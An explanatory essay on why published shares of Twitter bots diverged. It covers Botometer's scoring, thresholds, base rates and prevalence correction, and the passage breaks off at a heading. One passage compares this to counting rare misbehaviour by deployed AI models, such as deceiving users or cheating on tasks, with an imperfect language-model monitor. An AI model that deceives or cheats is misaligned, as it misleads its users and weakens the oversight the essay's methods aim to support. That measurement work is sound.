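# Why Estimates of Social Bot Prevalence Diverged, and What This Teaches About Measuring Rare AI Misbehavior

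## How many accounts were said to be bots, and what do the figures count?

A social bot is a social media account that presents itself as a person but is run wholly or partly by software. The simplest bots retweet or like any post that matches a keyword. More elaborate ones write posts, reply to people and go quiet at night as a human user would. Researchers have studied bots for well over a decade, mostly on Twitter (now X), and mostly because they worry that someone with a few thousand bots can make a candidate, a stock or a rumor look more popular than it is.

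Published estimates of how many accounts are bots vary widely. Twitter reported that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake or spam. The figure became famous in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy the company and then disputed it. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer examined the dispute at the time in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022). Musk's lawyers countered with a figure of 33% of "visible accounts".

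Most of the academic figures came from one tool, Botometer (first released in 2014 as BotOrNot), which scores an account from 0 to 1 by how much it resembles known bots. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), by members of the team behind Botometer, classified about 14 million accounts and estimated that 9 to 15% were bots. Other studies used the tool on narrower samples. *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016) covered accounts that tweeted about the election, and *Social Bots in Election Campaigns* (Keller and Klinger, 2019) covered followers of German political parties. The Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (Wojcik, Messing and colleagues, 2018) examined tweeted links. Adam Dunn and colleagues scored accounts that had tweeted about vaccines. They later shared their list of flagged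 accounts with two critics, Gallwitz and Kreil, who report how many were flagged in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022).

| Figure | Source | Year | Property counted | Population | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Twitter, in Nieman Lab | 2022 | False or spam accounts | Daily users | Accounts | Twitter's own review of sampled accounts |
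| 9–15% | Varol and colleagues | 2017 | Automated accounts | Active English-language accounts | Accounts | Botometer, several versions of the training data |
| 19% | Bessi and Ferrara | 2016 | Content from likely bots | 2016 US election discussion | Tweets | Botometer, cut-off 0.5 |
| 66% | Wojcik and colleagues | 2018 | Content from suspected automated accounts | Links to 2,315 popular websites | Tweeted links | Botometer, cut-off 0.43 |
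| 9.9% | Keller and Klinger | 2019 | Social bots | Followers of seven German parties, 2017 campaign | Followers | Botometer, cut-off 0.76 |
| 3.8% | Dunn and colleagues, in Gallwitz and Kreil | 2020 | Likely bots | 5.1 million accounts posting about vaccines | Accounts | Botometer, cut-off 0.5 |
| 33% | Musk's lawyers | 2022 | False or spam accounts | "Visible accounts" | Accounts | Botometer |

Most of these numbers could be true together, because no two rows estimate exactly the same quantity. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand, and it is defined by the property being measured, the population, the unit of counting and the period.

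Twitter counted fake and spam accounts to get its 5%, while Varol and colleagues counted automated accounts to get 9 to 15%, including many that Twitter did not object to, such as ones that pass on news. The denominators also differ, because Twitter's daily users include people who never post, whereas Varol and colleagues kept only accounts with at least 200 tweets in total and 90 within a three-month window. Many bots exist to post, so this filter probably raises their share.

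The choice of unit can matter even more. In *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, a survey of such estimates, Ferrara (2022) puts bots at 14.4% of the accounts in the 2016 election discussion but 18.45% of the content. Both figures are extrapolated from the 50,000 most active of some 2.8 million accounts, the only ones the classifier scored. The gap can be much wider for links, because a few accounts post so many of them. Wojcik and colleagues found that the 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of all links to popular news sites, while the 500 most active humans posted 6%.

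If one account in ten were a bot, the average bot would have to post about 17.5 times as many links as the average human for bots to post 66% of them, since 0.1 × 17.5 / (0.1 × 17.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.66. That rate is plausible for a script, so Pew's figure of two thirds is compatible with people owning nine in ten Twitter accounts. Pew's figure also depends slightly on the counting rule. It is 65% if each tweet counts once regardless of how many links it has, and 70% if links back to Twitter itself are excluded.

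Differences in population and cut-off together can change the figure just as much. The 3.8% figure covers anyone who used a vaccine-related keyword. *Not just conspiracy theories*, an analysis of 2,000 top accounts in the vaccine argument during the COVID-19 pandemic, used Pew's lower cut-off and classed 17% of the accounts with complete data as likely bots. The two figures come from different accounts, years and cut-offs, so neither is evidence against the other.

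Twitter's 5% and Musk's 33% are harder to reconcile. Both are supposed to measure the share of false or spam accounts, so they could both be correct only if that share were much higher among "visible accounts" than among "daily users".

Compatible does not mean correct, of course. Six of the seven rows rest on Botometer, and its mistakes carry over into all six.

Ferrara concludes that accounts engaged in spam make up between 9 and 21%, averaging about 12.5% "of the total Twitter accounts", but the studies behind that average can't support an estimate for Twitter as a whole. They covered only people discussing the 2018 US midterms, people involved in a 2017 disinformation campaign against Emmanuel Macron, and active English-language accounts. For content, Ferrara gives a range of roughly 18 to 30%, which leaves out the 66% from Pew that appears in the same summary.

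In late 2022 Musk ran two polls on Twitter, one on reinstating Donald Trump's account and one on whether Musk should step down as chief executive. *BotPercent* (2023) estimates that about 8 to 14% of the users who retweeted, liked or commented on the polls were bots, and suggests that bots could have changed the outcome. But who voted is not public, so the share of bots among the voters is unknown. Even if bots had cast 14% of the votes in the second poll, all for the winning side, removing them would have reduced that side from 57.5% to 43.5% of all votes cast, still more than the losing side's 42.5%.

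### What counts as a bot

Some of the disagreement is over what "social bot" means. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it broadly, as any social media account that is totally or partially automated. Ferrara requires that software control the account exclusively or predominantly, with the aim of mimicking a human user. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) uses the term for fully automated accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil use the narrowest definition, in which a malicious operator runs the account automatically, passes it off as a person and uses it to manipulate public opinion.

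Twitter's own rules focus instead on behavior. Its spam policy covers commercial promotion, attempts to make accounts or content look more popular than they are, and coordinated activity through multiple or fake accounts. Both software and people can do all of this. Ferrara therefore puts troll accounts, like those of Russia's Internet Research Agency, in a separate category, because human operators often control them.

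In the Nieman Lab article, Yang and Menczer complain that people use "fake accounts", "spam accounts" and "bots" interchangeably. A fake account impersonates a person, a spam account mass-produces unsolicited promotion, and a bot is at least partly controlled by software. One account can be all three or only one. Researchers sometimes group fake accounts, spammers and malicious bots as "inauthentic accounts", which Yang and Menczer think is roughly what Twitter was counting. They were unsure what Musk had in mind.

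Whether an account counts as a bot can depend on the definition. Pew lists Museum Bot, which posts random images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, as an example of a Twitter bot. It is automated but deceives nobody, so Gallwitz and Kreil would not call it a social bot. If a woman's Instagram pictures are posted to Twitter automatically, her account is partly automated, which is enough to meet the definition used by Cresci and colleagues. Gallwitz and Kreil count people like her as human, and Cresci and colleagues criticize them for this. A clerk in a troll factory who types every post by hand under a false name is not a bot under any definition that requires automation, but is the sort of user Twitter's spam policy is aimed at. Of these examples, only a script that poses as a voter and floods Twitter with praise for a candidate gets the same answer under all the definitions.

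Cresci and colleagues recommend defining bots by objective criteria, such as the use of automation, rather than subjective ones. This seems sensible for comparing studies, since intent is hard to judge from a profile. But the resulting count includes harmless accounts, such as museums that post by script, so it doesn't measure what most of the public wants to know, such as how much grassroots support is fake.

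Software runs some accounts, called "cyborgs", with occasional human intervention, and Varol and colleagues say it is unclear how to label them. If an evaluator labels them human but tests a detector that treats any partial automation as bot activity, the evaluator will record false alarms only because the two definitions of a bot differ.

Twitter users also call each other bots during arguments, sometimes to dismiss the other side. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a large study of such accusations since Twitter's first years, warns researchers not to accept them uncritically as evidence that an account is a bot.

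### Scores, thresholds and errors

Once researchers have defined a bot, they need a classifier to sort millions of accounts. This program gives each account a score, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts. The researchers then choose a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser point out that Wojcik and colleagues at Pew chose 0.43, while Keller and Klinger chose 0.76 in their German study. An account that scored 0.6 would therefore count as a bot in the Pew study but not in the German one.

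Now imagine 1,000 accounts, of which 100 really are bots. The true share, here 10%, is the prevalence. At some threshold an invented classifier sorts them like this:

| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Humans | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of bots that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of humans that it leaves unflagged, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of humans that it flags, which is the remaining 10%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. More than half of the flagged accounts are therefore human, even though the classifier leaves 90% of humans unflagged.

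The flagged share, called the apparent prevalence, is 17%. It overstates the true share of bots because the 90 wrongly flagged humans outnumber the 20 missed bots. With other error rates, it could be too low.

Raising the threshold flags fewer humans but also catches fewer bots, so specificity rises and sensitivity falls. To describe a classifier across all thresholds, researchers often report its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC does not depend on prevalence, and it stayed at 0.85 when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their combined data so that bots made up 15% of it. Precision, however, falls as bots get rarer.

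All of this assumes that somebody knows which 100 accounts are the bots. Ground truth means the labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a classifier. These labels can be wrong, because they are usually the judgments of people who looked at public profiles, and often only an account's owner could say for sure whether it is a bot.

The same difficulty arises in measuring how often a deployed AI model misbehaves, meaning that it does something its developer or users would reject if they saw it, such as deceiving them or cheating on a task. When misbehavior is rare, nobody can read enough transcripts to count it by hand, so a monitor, usually another language model, flags suspicious ones. The monitor flags some harmless transcripts and misses some that show misbehavior. People disagree about which of the flagged transcripts really show deception or cheating, so the labels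 for checking the monitor are also disputed.

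## How did Botometer turn accounts into a count?

Botometer was a free website and programming interface that researchers at Indiana University ran for Twitter users. Someone could enter one account's name and get a score, or submit thousands or millions of accounts to count the bots among them.

### From an account to a score

The program first downloaded up to 200 of the account's most recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. Varol and colleagues kept the numbers this low because Twitter limited how much data outsiders could download. They acknowledge that small samples make the measurements noisier.

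From these tweets and the account's profile, the program computed about 1,150 numbers, called features, in six classes:

- User features come from the profile, such as the account's age or the number of digits in its name.
- Friend features describe the accounts that it retweets or mentions, and those that retweet or mention it.
- Network features describe the pattern of links that retweets, mentions and shared hashtags create.
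- Temporal features describe the timing of posts.
- Content features cover the length of tweets and the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.
- Sentiment features measure emotional tone.

Botometer has so many features because it summarizes most measurements with eight statistics. For the time between consecutive tweets, for instance, it uses the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and entropy. An account that tweets every hour on the hour, as @big_ben_clock does, would have a standard deviation near zero. But Varol and colleagues found that the ten most informative features were enough for an AUC of 0.9.

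Botometer then classified the account with a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree applied a series of yes-or-no tests to the account's features and ended at "bot" or "human". The trees differed because each was trained on a different random part of the training data. The raw score was the share of trees that ended at "bot", so an account that 70 trees classified as a bot scored 0.7.

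Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) report in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* that many users misread a score of 0.7 as meaning that the account has a 70% chance of being a bot, or that it is 70% automated. Most raw scores also fell near the middle of the range, which made most accounts look ambiguous.

Version 3 of the tool, released in May 2018, therefore calibrated the scores. The developers fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a raw score into the share of training accounts with similar scores that were labeled as bots. The curve keeps accounts in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but a threshold of 0.7 on the raw score is not equivalent to 0.7 on the calibrated score. The website then multiplied the calibrated score by five so that users would be less likely to read it as a probability.

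### From a score to a probability

Even a calibrated score is the probability that an account is a bot only for accounts drawn from the training data, which Yang and colleagues describe as roughly half bots. (The datasets they list contain 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans, or about two thirds bots, so they may have balanced the data first.) Bots are rarer on Twitter, so an account there with the same score is less likely to be a bot.

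Version 3 added a second number to deal with this, the "complete automation probability" or CAP. It comes from Bayes' rule:

P(bot | S) = π × P(S | bot) / [π × P(S | bot) + (1 − π) × P(S | human)]

S is the raw score, and π is the prior, the share of accounts one assumes are bots before seeing the score. P(S | bot) and P(S | human) describe how common the score is among bots and among humans. Yang and colleagues estimated both by fitting smooth curves to the scores of labeled accounts, and set π to 0.15.

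Suppose that a certain raw score is four times as common among bots as among humans. With a 50% prior, the probability that the account is a bot is 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. With a 15% prior it is 0.15 × 4 / (0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 1), or 41%. Other scores shift in the same way:

| How many times as common the score is among bots | Probability with a 50% prior | Probability with a 15% prior |
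|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5.7 | 85% | 50% |
| 51 | 98% | 90% |

If half the accounts in the training data were bots, the middle column is the calibrated score and the right-hand column is the CAP. In that case, an account needed a calibrated score of 0.85, or 4.25 out of 5 on the website, to reach a CAP of 50%. Anyone who counted accounts scoring 2.5 out of 5 or higher as bots was including accounts with a CAP as low as 15%.

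Yang and colleagues note that the right prior depends on the sample, and that a list of suspicious accounts would need a higher one, but Botometer applied a prior of 15% to every account. The CAP also corrects only for the mix of bots and humans. If bots on Twitter tend to score lower than the bots in the training data, the two curves are wrong as well, and changing the prior can't fix them.

The 15% itself came from Botometer. It is the top of the 9% to 15% range that Varol and colleagues had estimated with version 2. If the developers had used 9% instead, the account in the example would have had a CAP of 28%. With Twitter's own figure of 5%, the CAP would have been 17%.

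Gallwitz and Kreil call this way of counting circular. They point out that nobody had checked the 15% by hand, and that choosing a threshold to measure how common bots are requires first assuming how common they are. They are right on both points. A cut-off of 0.5 on the calibrated score minimizes errors if half of all accounts are bots, but 0.85 is better if 15% are.

The result clearly depends on the accounts as well as the assumption. Gallwitz and Kreil themselves report that a threshold of 0.5 flagged 3.8% of accounts posting about vaccines and 67% of accounts following German parties. Researchers can also avoid the circularity by measuring the tool's error rates on a hand-checked sample of the accounts in question. Few studies did that, and the 15% figure spread. Even Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who criticize the tool, took the figure from Varol and colleagues when they simulated Twitter's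 general population.

### Where 9 to 15% came from

Varol and colleagues started with an older collection of about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. Other researchers had caught the bots years earlier with "honeypots", accounts that posted meaningless messages so that only bots would follow them. Of the four kinds of classifier the team tried on this collection, the random forest did best, with an AUC of 0.95. They measured this by cross-validation, training the model on four fifths of the accounts, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. The test accounts therefore always came from the same collection as the training accounts.

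The team then tested the model on current accounts. Starting in October 2015, they monitored about 10% of all public tweets for three months and found about 14 million active English-language accounts. They scored all of these with the honeypot model, drew 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range, and labeled those 3,000 by hand with the help of volunteers. The model's AUC fell to 0.85 on these newer accounts. A model trained only on the hand-labeled accounts reached 0.89, and one trained on both collections reached 0.94.

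Newer bots were harder to tell from people. When the team scored both collections with a single model, the scores of humans in both clustered around 0.1, those of the honeypot bots around 0.9, and those of the newer bots around 0.6.

Varol and colleagues turned scores into a count by trying every threshold on the labeled accounts, keeping the one that classified the most accounts correctly, and applying it to the 14 million. They repeated this for each model. The estimated share of bots was 9% with the honeypot model and up to 15% with models trained on the hand-labeled accounts. Models trained on mixtures of the two collections gave estimates in between.

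The range of 9 to 15% comes from changing the training data, which moved the team's estimate by about 840,000 accounts. It is not a margin of error around one measurement. With 14 million accounts, sampling error would be negligible by comparison.

Varol and colleagues treat the two figures as lower and upper bounds, and add that even 15% may be too low, since very sophisticated bots could have fooled the volunteers. But they also found that the classifier mistook some people for bots, either because apps on other platforms posted to Twitter for them or because they tweeted in several languages. It also flagged organizations whose staff shared an account. Overall, it wrongly flagged 15% of the hand-labeled humans and missed 11% of the hand-labeled bots.

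Those error rates don't apply directly to the 14 million accounts, because the hand-labeled sample was chosen to cover the whole score range and so had a much larger share of ambiguous accounts than Twitter does. The team reweighted the honeypot model's results to match the larger population and got an accuracy of 86%. The model therefore still misclassified about one account in seven, which is about as many accounts as the highest estimate of bots. The count could be right only if the number of humans wrongly counted as bots happened to equal the number of bots missed.

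The most accurate threshold doesn't necessarily flag as many accounts as there are bots. If one threshold wrongly flags 60 humans and misses 10 bots, and another wrongly flags 50 humans and misses 50 bots, the first is more accurate because it makes 70 errors rather than 100. But it overcounts bots by 50, while the second gives the correct total because its errors cancel out.

### The choice of threshold

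Later researchers who used the tool had to choose their own threshold. Wojcik and colleagues at Pew, who explained their choice in more detail than most, settled on 0.43. Varol and colleagues had found that the most accurate threshold was between 0.43 and 0.49 depending on the model, with the lower value suited to newer bots. The Pew team found that the best threshold was 0.37 for 100 accounts they had labeled themselves and 0.42 for another 206 that two outside groups had labeled. Even at 0.42, only about 78% of the classifications of those 206 accounts were correct.

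The most common threshold was a score of 0.5, which Bessi and Ferrara used, but some researchers used 0.7 or 0.8, and Keller and Klinger used 0.76. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that set a threshold of 0.25 on the CAP instead of the score. This was stricter than the usual 0.5, because a CAP of 0.25 corresponds to a calibrated score of about 0.65 in the table above.

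The same threshold can also mean different things in different versions of the tool. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the German study in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76, 51.8% of the followers were classified as bots, compared with 9.9% in Keller and Klinger's original study. Gallwitz and Kreil attributed the difference to false alarms, especially on inactive accounts and accounts with a single tweet. The switch to calibrated scores in 2018 may also explain part of it, if the original study used version 2, as its 2017 data suggest. Both explanations are more likely than a fivefold rise in bots.

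Botometer's developers warned against this use of the scores, writing on their website that setting an arbitrary threshold was "probably not the best way to think about it". Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) show in *Botometer 101*, a tutorial for social scientists, that the choice of threshold can change a ranking. They collected 2,000 tweets on each of three topics, the cryptocurrencies SHIB and FLOKI and Apple's stock, and compared the shares that came from likely bots. With a threshold of 0.5, SHIB had the largest share, followed by FLOKI and then Apple. With a threshold of 0.7, Apple had the largest share and the two cryptocurrencies were indistinguishable.

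Both results describe the data correctly. Many of the accounts tweeting about the cryptocurrencies scored around 0.6, so they counted as bots at the lower threshold and as humans at the higher one. Fewer of the accounts tweeting about Apple scored above 0.5, but more of those that did had scores close to 1.

Yang, Ferrara and Menczer advise researchers to label a batch of accounts from their own data and see which threshold works best on it. For researchers who can't do this, they advise at least running the analysis with several thresholds. They most recommend comparing whole distributions of scores, for example between accounts discussing a topic and a suitable baseline. They also recommend scoring accounts soon after collecting the tweets, because a score reflects only the latest 200 tweets and changes as the account posts more.

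This is sound advice for comparing how automated two discussions are, but it is less helpful for estimating how many bots there are, because a distribution of scores doesn't give that number.

### Version 4, and what remains of the tool

Botometer's versions before 2020 put all bots into a single class. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, argue that this was why the tool missed new kinds of bots. Bots' behavior varies more from one dataset to the next than people's does. Fake followers, which are accounts sold to customers who want to look popular, stand out by the ratio of accounts they follow to accounts that follow them. Political spambots stand out more by the emotional tone of their tweets.

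Version 4 therefore combined the old kind of classifier, trained on all the data, with several specialized ones, each trained on one type of bot and an equal number of humans. For a new account, the program compared the general classifier's confidence that the account was human with each specialized classifier's confidence that it was a bot, then used the score from the most confident classifier. If the general classifier gives 0.3, its confidence that the account is human is 0.7. If the spam classifier then gives 0.85, the account scores 0.85, but if no specialized classifier gives more than 0.6, the account scores 0.3. This rule moved scores toward 0 or 1.

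In cross-validation the new version reached an AUC of 0.99. The more informative test used datasets that the team had left out of the training. Averaged over six of these, two of which shared some bots with the training data, recall doubled from 42% to 84% and precision rose from 52% to 64%. On a larger set that combined most of the test data, recall rose less, from 77% to 86%, and precision stayed at 70%. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on the choice of datasets, so a critic could discredit any method by picking the right ones. A developer could also pick datasets that make a method look good.

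An upgrade like this changes the count even if Twitter stays the same. If precision stayed constant while recall rose from 77% to 86%, version 4 would flag about 12% more accounts in the same population. Someone comparing a study from 2019 with one from 2021 could easily mistake this increase for growth in bots.

The meaning of the CAP also changed. CNetS, the Indiana University center behind the tool, announced in *Botometer V4* (2020) that the CAP now gave the probability that an account with a given score *or higher* was automated. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer give the example of an account scoring 0.96 with a CAP of 90%, so 10% of the accounts above 0.96 would be human. They call this a false positive rate of 10%, but it is one minus the precision. The actual false positive rate would normally be far smaller.

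The developers released BotometerLite, a simpler model that needs only an account's profile, alongside version 4. Under Twitter's limits, a researcher with one access key could score at most 43,200 accounts a day with the full model, so scoring the 14 million accounts in the 2017 study would have taken almost eleven months. BotometerLite could score about 8.6 million a day.

All of this depended on free data from Twitter. In February 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access within a week (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*). By May, Botometer's developers expected the tool to stop working within days, according to an opinion article in The Hill.

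In June 2024, Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) opened access to Botometer X, an archive of scores based on data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. Researchers can still submit their own Twitter data for new scores, according to the catalog entry for the university's *Botometer Pro Api*. The archived scores come from BotometerLite, and CNetS cautioned when that model was released that its scores differ from those of the full model. A threshold from one of the earlier studies would therefore not pick out the same accounts in the archive.

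## How can an accurate classifier miscount something rare?

The invented classifier in the table of 1,000 accounts catches 80% of bots and leaves 90% of humans unflagged. It classifies 89% of the accounts correctly, yet it flags 17% of them when only 10% are bots. The example assumes that the labels used to check the classifier are correct, so bad labels don't explain the overcount. It happens because humans far outnumber bots, so the classifier wrongly flags more humans (90) than it misses bots (20). The overcount gets worse as bots get rarer.

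### From the true share to the flagged share

Every flagged account is either a bot that the classifier caught or a human that it flagged by mistake. The caught bots make up a share of all accounts equal to the prevalence times the sensitivity. The wrongly flagged humans make up the remaining accounts times the false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. Together they give the apparent prevalence:

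apparent prevalence = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In the example this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17. If the classifier stays the same and only the share of bots changes, the formula gives these results:

| True share of bots | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 89% |
| 33% | 33% | 80% |
| 10% | 17% | 47% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
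| 0% | 10% | 0% |

The classifier flags 10% of humans, so the flagged share never drops below 10%, even if there are no bots. If bots fall from 1% of accounts to 0.1%, the flagged share only falls from 10.7% to 10.1%. The classifier's two kinds of error, flagging humans and missing bots, cancel only when a third of accounts are bots. Above that share, the classifier undercounts bots because the bots it misses outnumber the humans it wrongly flags.

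The classifier's accuracy doesn't reflect this problem. It labels 85% of accounts correctly in the first row and 90% in the last, even though its count is worse in the last. If one account in 1,000 were a bot, a program that never flagged any account would be 99.9% accurate.

### Botometer with fewer bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser demonstrated the effect with real Botometer scores. They combined 4,134 accounts, most of them easy for a person to classify: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that mostly announce themselves as bots, and the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labeled by hand. Bots made up 40% of this collection. To imitate Twitter, they then randomly drew 100,000 accounts from it, with repeats, to create a sample that was 15% bots.

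At the German election study's threshold of 0.76, precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.20, meaning that 41% of the flagged accounts were human and the tool missed four out of five bots. When the humans were all German politicians, precision was 0.24 and recall was 0.10. A threshold of 0.25 on the CAP did only slightly better, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.29 on all the data, and 0.30 and 0.18 with the German politicians.

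Because the AUC stays the same whatever the share of bots, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area fell from 0.77 to 0.50 on all the data and from 0.81 to 0.30 with the German politicians. Random guessing would score about 0.15 when 15% of the accounts are bots.

The area rose instead for one combination, which paired the German politicians with just 27 German-language bots, so bots made up 5% of it before the resampling. Raising their share to 15% increased the area from 0.10 to 0.27, though the tool and its scores were the same.

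We can use these results to calculate how the tool would perform with other shares of bots. If 15% of accounts are bots and the tool catches 20% of them, the caught bots are 3% of all accounts. They make up 59% of the flagged accounts, so the tool flags 3% / 0.59, or about 5.1% of all accounts. The other 2.1% are humans flagged by mistake. Since humans are 85% of the population, the false positive rate is 2.1 / 85, or about 2.5%. The same steps give a false positive rate of about 5.6% for the German politicians.

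| True share of bots | Flagged, all data | Precision, all data | Flagged, German politicians | Precision, German politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.1% | 59% | 6.3% | 24% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 30% | 5.8% | 9% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 8% | 5.6% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

On all the data, the tool would flag about a third as many accounts as there are bots if 15% of accounts were bots, but more than twice as many if 1% were. With the German politicians, the flagged share hardly depends on the number of bots, so a researcher who found that 6% of such accounts were flagged couldn't tell whether there were many bots or none.

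These error rates don't apply to Twitter as a whole, because members of parliament and bots that announce themselves aren't typical of its users and bots. But when bots are rare, precision would still drop sharply with any false positive rate that isn't close to zero.

### Correcting the count

Medical screening has the same problem, and there is a standard correction for it. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by solving the formula for apparent prevalence for the true prevalence:

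prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction subtracts the false positive rate, which is the share of humans that the classifier flags, from the share of all accounts that it flags. It then divides the result by the share of bots that the classifier flags minus the false positive rate. For the invented classifier, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true share of bots.

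If a classifier flags bots and humans at the same rate, its flags contain no information about which accounts are bots, and the correction would divide by zero. If the two rates are close, the correction magnifies any error in them. For the German politicians, the difference is only 0.10 − 0.056 = 0.044. If 15% of accounts were bots, overstating the false positive rate by one percentage point would lower the estimate by about 25 points, to −10%.

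The result can also be negative or above 100%. Edwards and colleagues explain that this happens when no true prevalence could produce the observed share with the assumed error rates. A small mismatch can be due to chance, but a large one means that the assumed error rates are wrong for the population being measured.

### Why specificity matters most

Researchers never know the error rates exactly. They estimate sensitivity from a number of known bots and specificity from a number of known humans. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the corrected estimate adds up the uncertainty from each source:

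variance = [A(1 − A)/n + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

A is the apparent prevalence among n scored accounts, and P is the corrected prevalence. Se is the sensitivity, measured on m known bots, and Sp is the specificity, measured on r known humans.

When bots are rare, P² is tiny and (1 − P)² is close to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, uncertainty about specificity gets almost 10,000 times as much weight as uncertainty about sensitivity, because specificity applies to all the accounts that aren't bots and sensitivity only to the few that are.

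Suppose that 1% of accounts are bots, and that a much better classifier than the earlier one catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of humans. A researcher scores a million accounts and has 500 known bots and 500 known humans. Each source then contributes the following standard error to the estimate:

| Source of uncertainty | Measured on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 1,000,000 scored accounts | 0.02 percentage points |
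| Sensitivity | 500 known bots | 0.02 percentage points |
| Specificity | 500 known humans | 0.56 percentage points |

The 95% interval would run from about −0.1% to 2.1%, even with a million scored accounts. The estimate depends heavily on the roughly five people, out of 500 known humans, whom the classifier would wrongly flag. To reduce the standard error due to specificity to 0.1 percentage points, the researcher would need about 15,500 known humans.

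In an East African health survey described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had tried the same kind of test on 221 people with HIV, detecting 208, and on 32 people without HIV, wrongly flagging one. Correcting for these error rates gave a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance came from estimating the false positive rate on only 32 people. If the separate study had instead included 221 people without HIV and 32 with it, and found the same error rates, the standard error would have been about 2.1 points.

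The variance formula also has a flaw that matters for rare targets. If the classifier flags none of the known humans, the specificity term becomes zero, as if the researcher had proved that false positives never happen. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that confidence intervals based on this formula are known to perform poorly because they assume normally distributed errors.

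### The Santa Clara antibody survey

This problem was central to a dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 a Stanford team led by Bendavid tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for how the sample differed from the county's population, the team estimated that 2.5 to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which meant 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases. If so, the virus killed 0.12 to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with earlier estimates of 0.5 to 1%.

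*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalyzed the data. The evidence for the test's specificity was its correct results for 399 of 401 people known not to have antibodies. Two errors in 401 is a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would account for about 17 of the 50 positives. But two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A false positive rate of 1.5% would explain all 50 positives, and would still leave a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer errors among 401 people.

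Gelman and Carpenter treated prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns and calculated which combinations fit the data. Unlike the simple correction, this Bayesian method can't produce a negative prevalence, because it allows only values between 0 and 1. Their 95% interval for the share of people infected was 0 to 1.8%, before any adjustment for who took part. They concluded that the survey was consistent with the team's claims but also with almost no infections.

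The Stanford team then gathered more evidence on the test, bringing the total to 3,324 known negatives with 16 false positives. In *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, Gelman (2020) fitted the same model to the evidence from before and after this addition. The lower end of the interval rose from 0.1% to 0.7%, while the upper end stayed at 1.9%. The survey had the same 50 positives among 3,330 people, so the narrower interval came entirely from knowing more about the test.

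Even this assumes that the test worked equally well everywhere. The new evidence came from 13 studies whose results differed: one found no false positives among 1,102 people, while another found 4 among 150. When Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates vary between studies, but assumed they did not vary much, the interval widened to between 0.1 and 2.1%. With a weaker assumption, the upper end was 16%, because only three studies had measured sensitivity, so sensitivity could have been very low in Santa Clara.

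The team's final paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), combined the studies of the test's accuracy and estimated a prevalence of 1.2% (interval 0.7 to 1.8%). Weighting the participants to match the county's population raised this to 2.8% (interval 1.3 to 4.2%). The weighting changed the estimate more than the correction for the test's errors did.

### Error rates from the wrong sample

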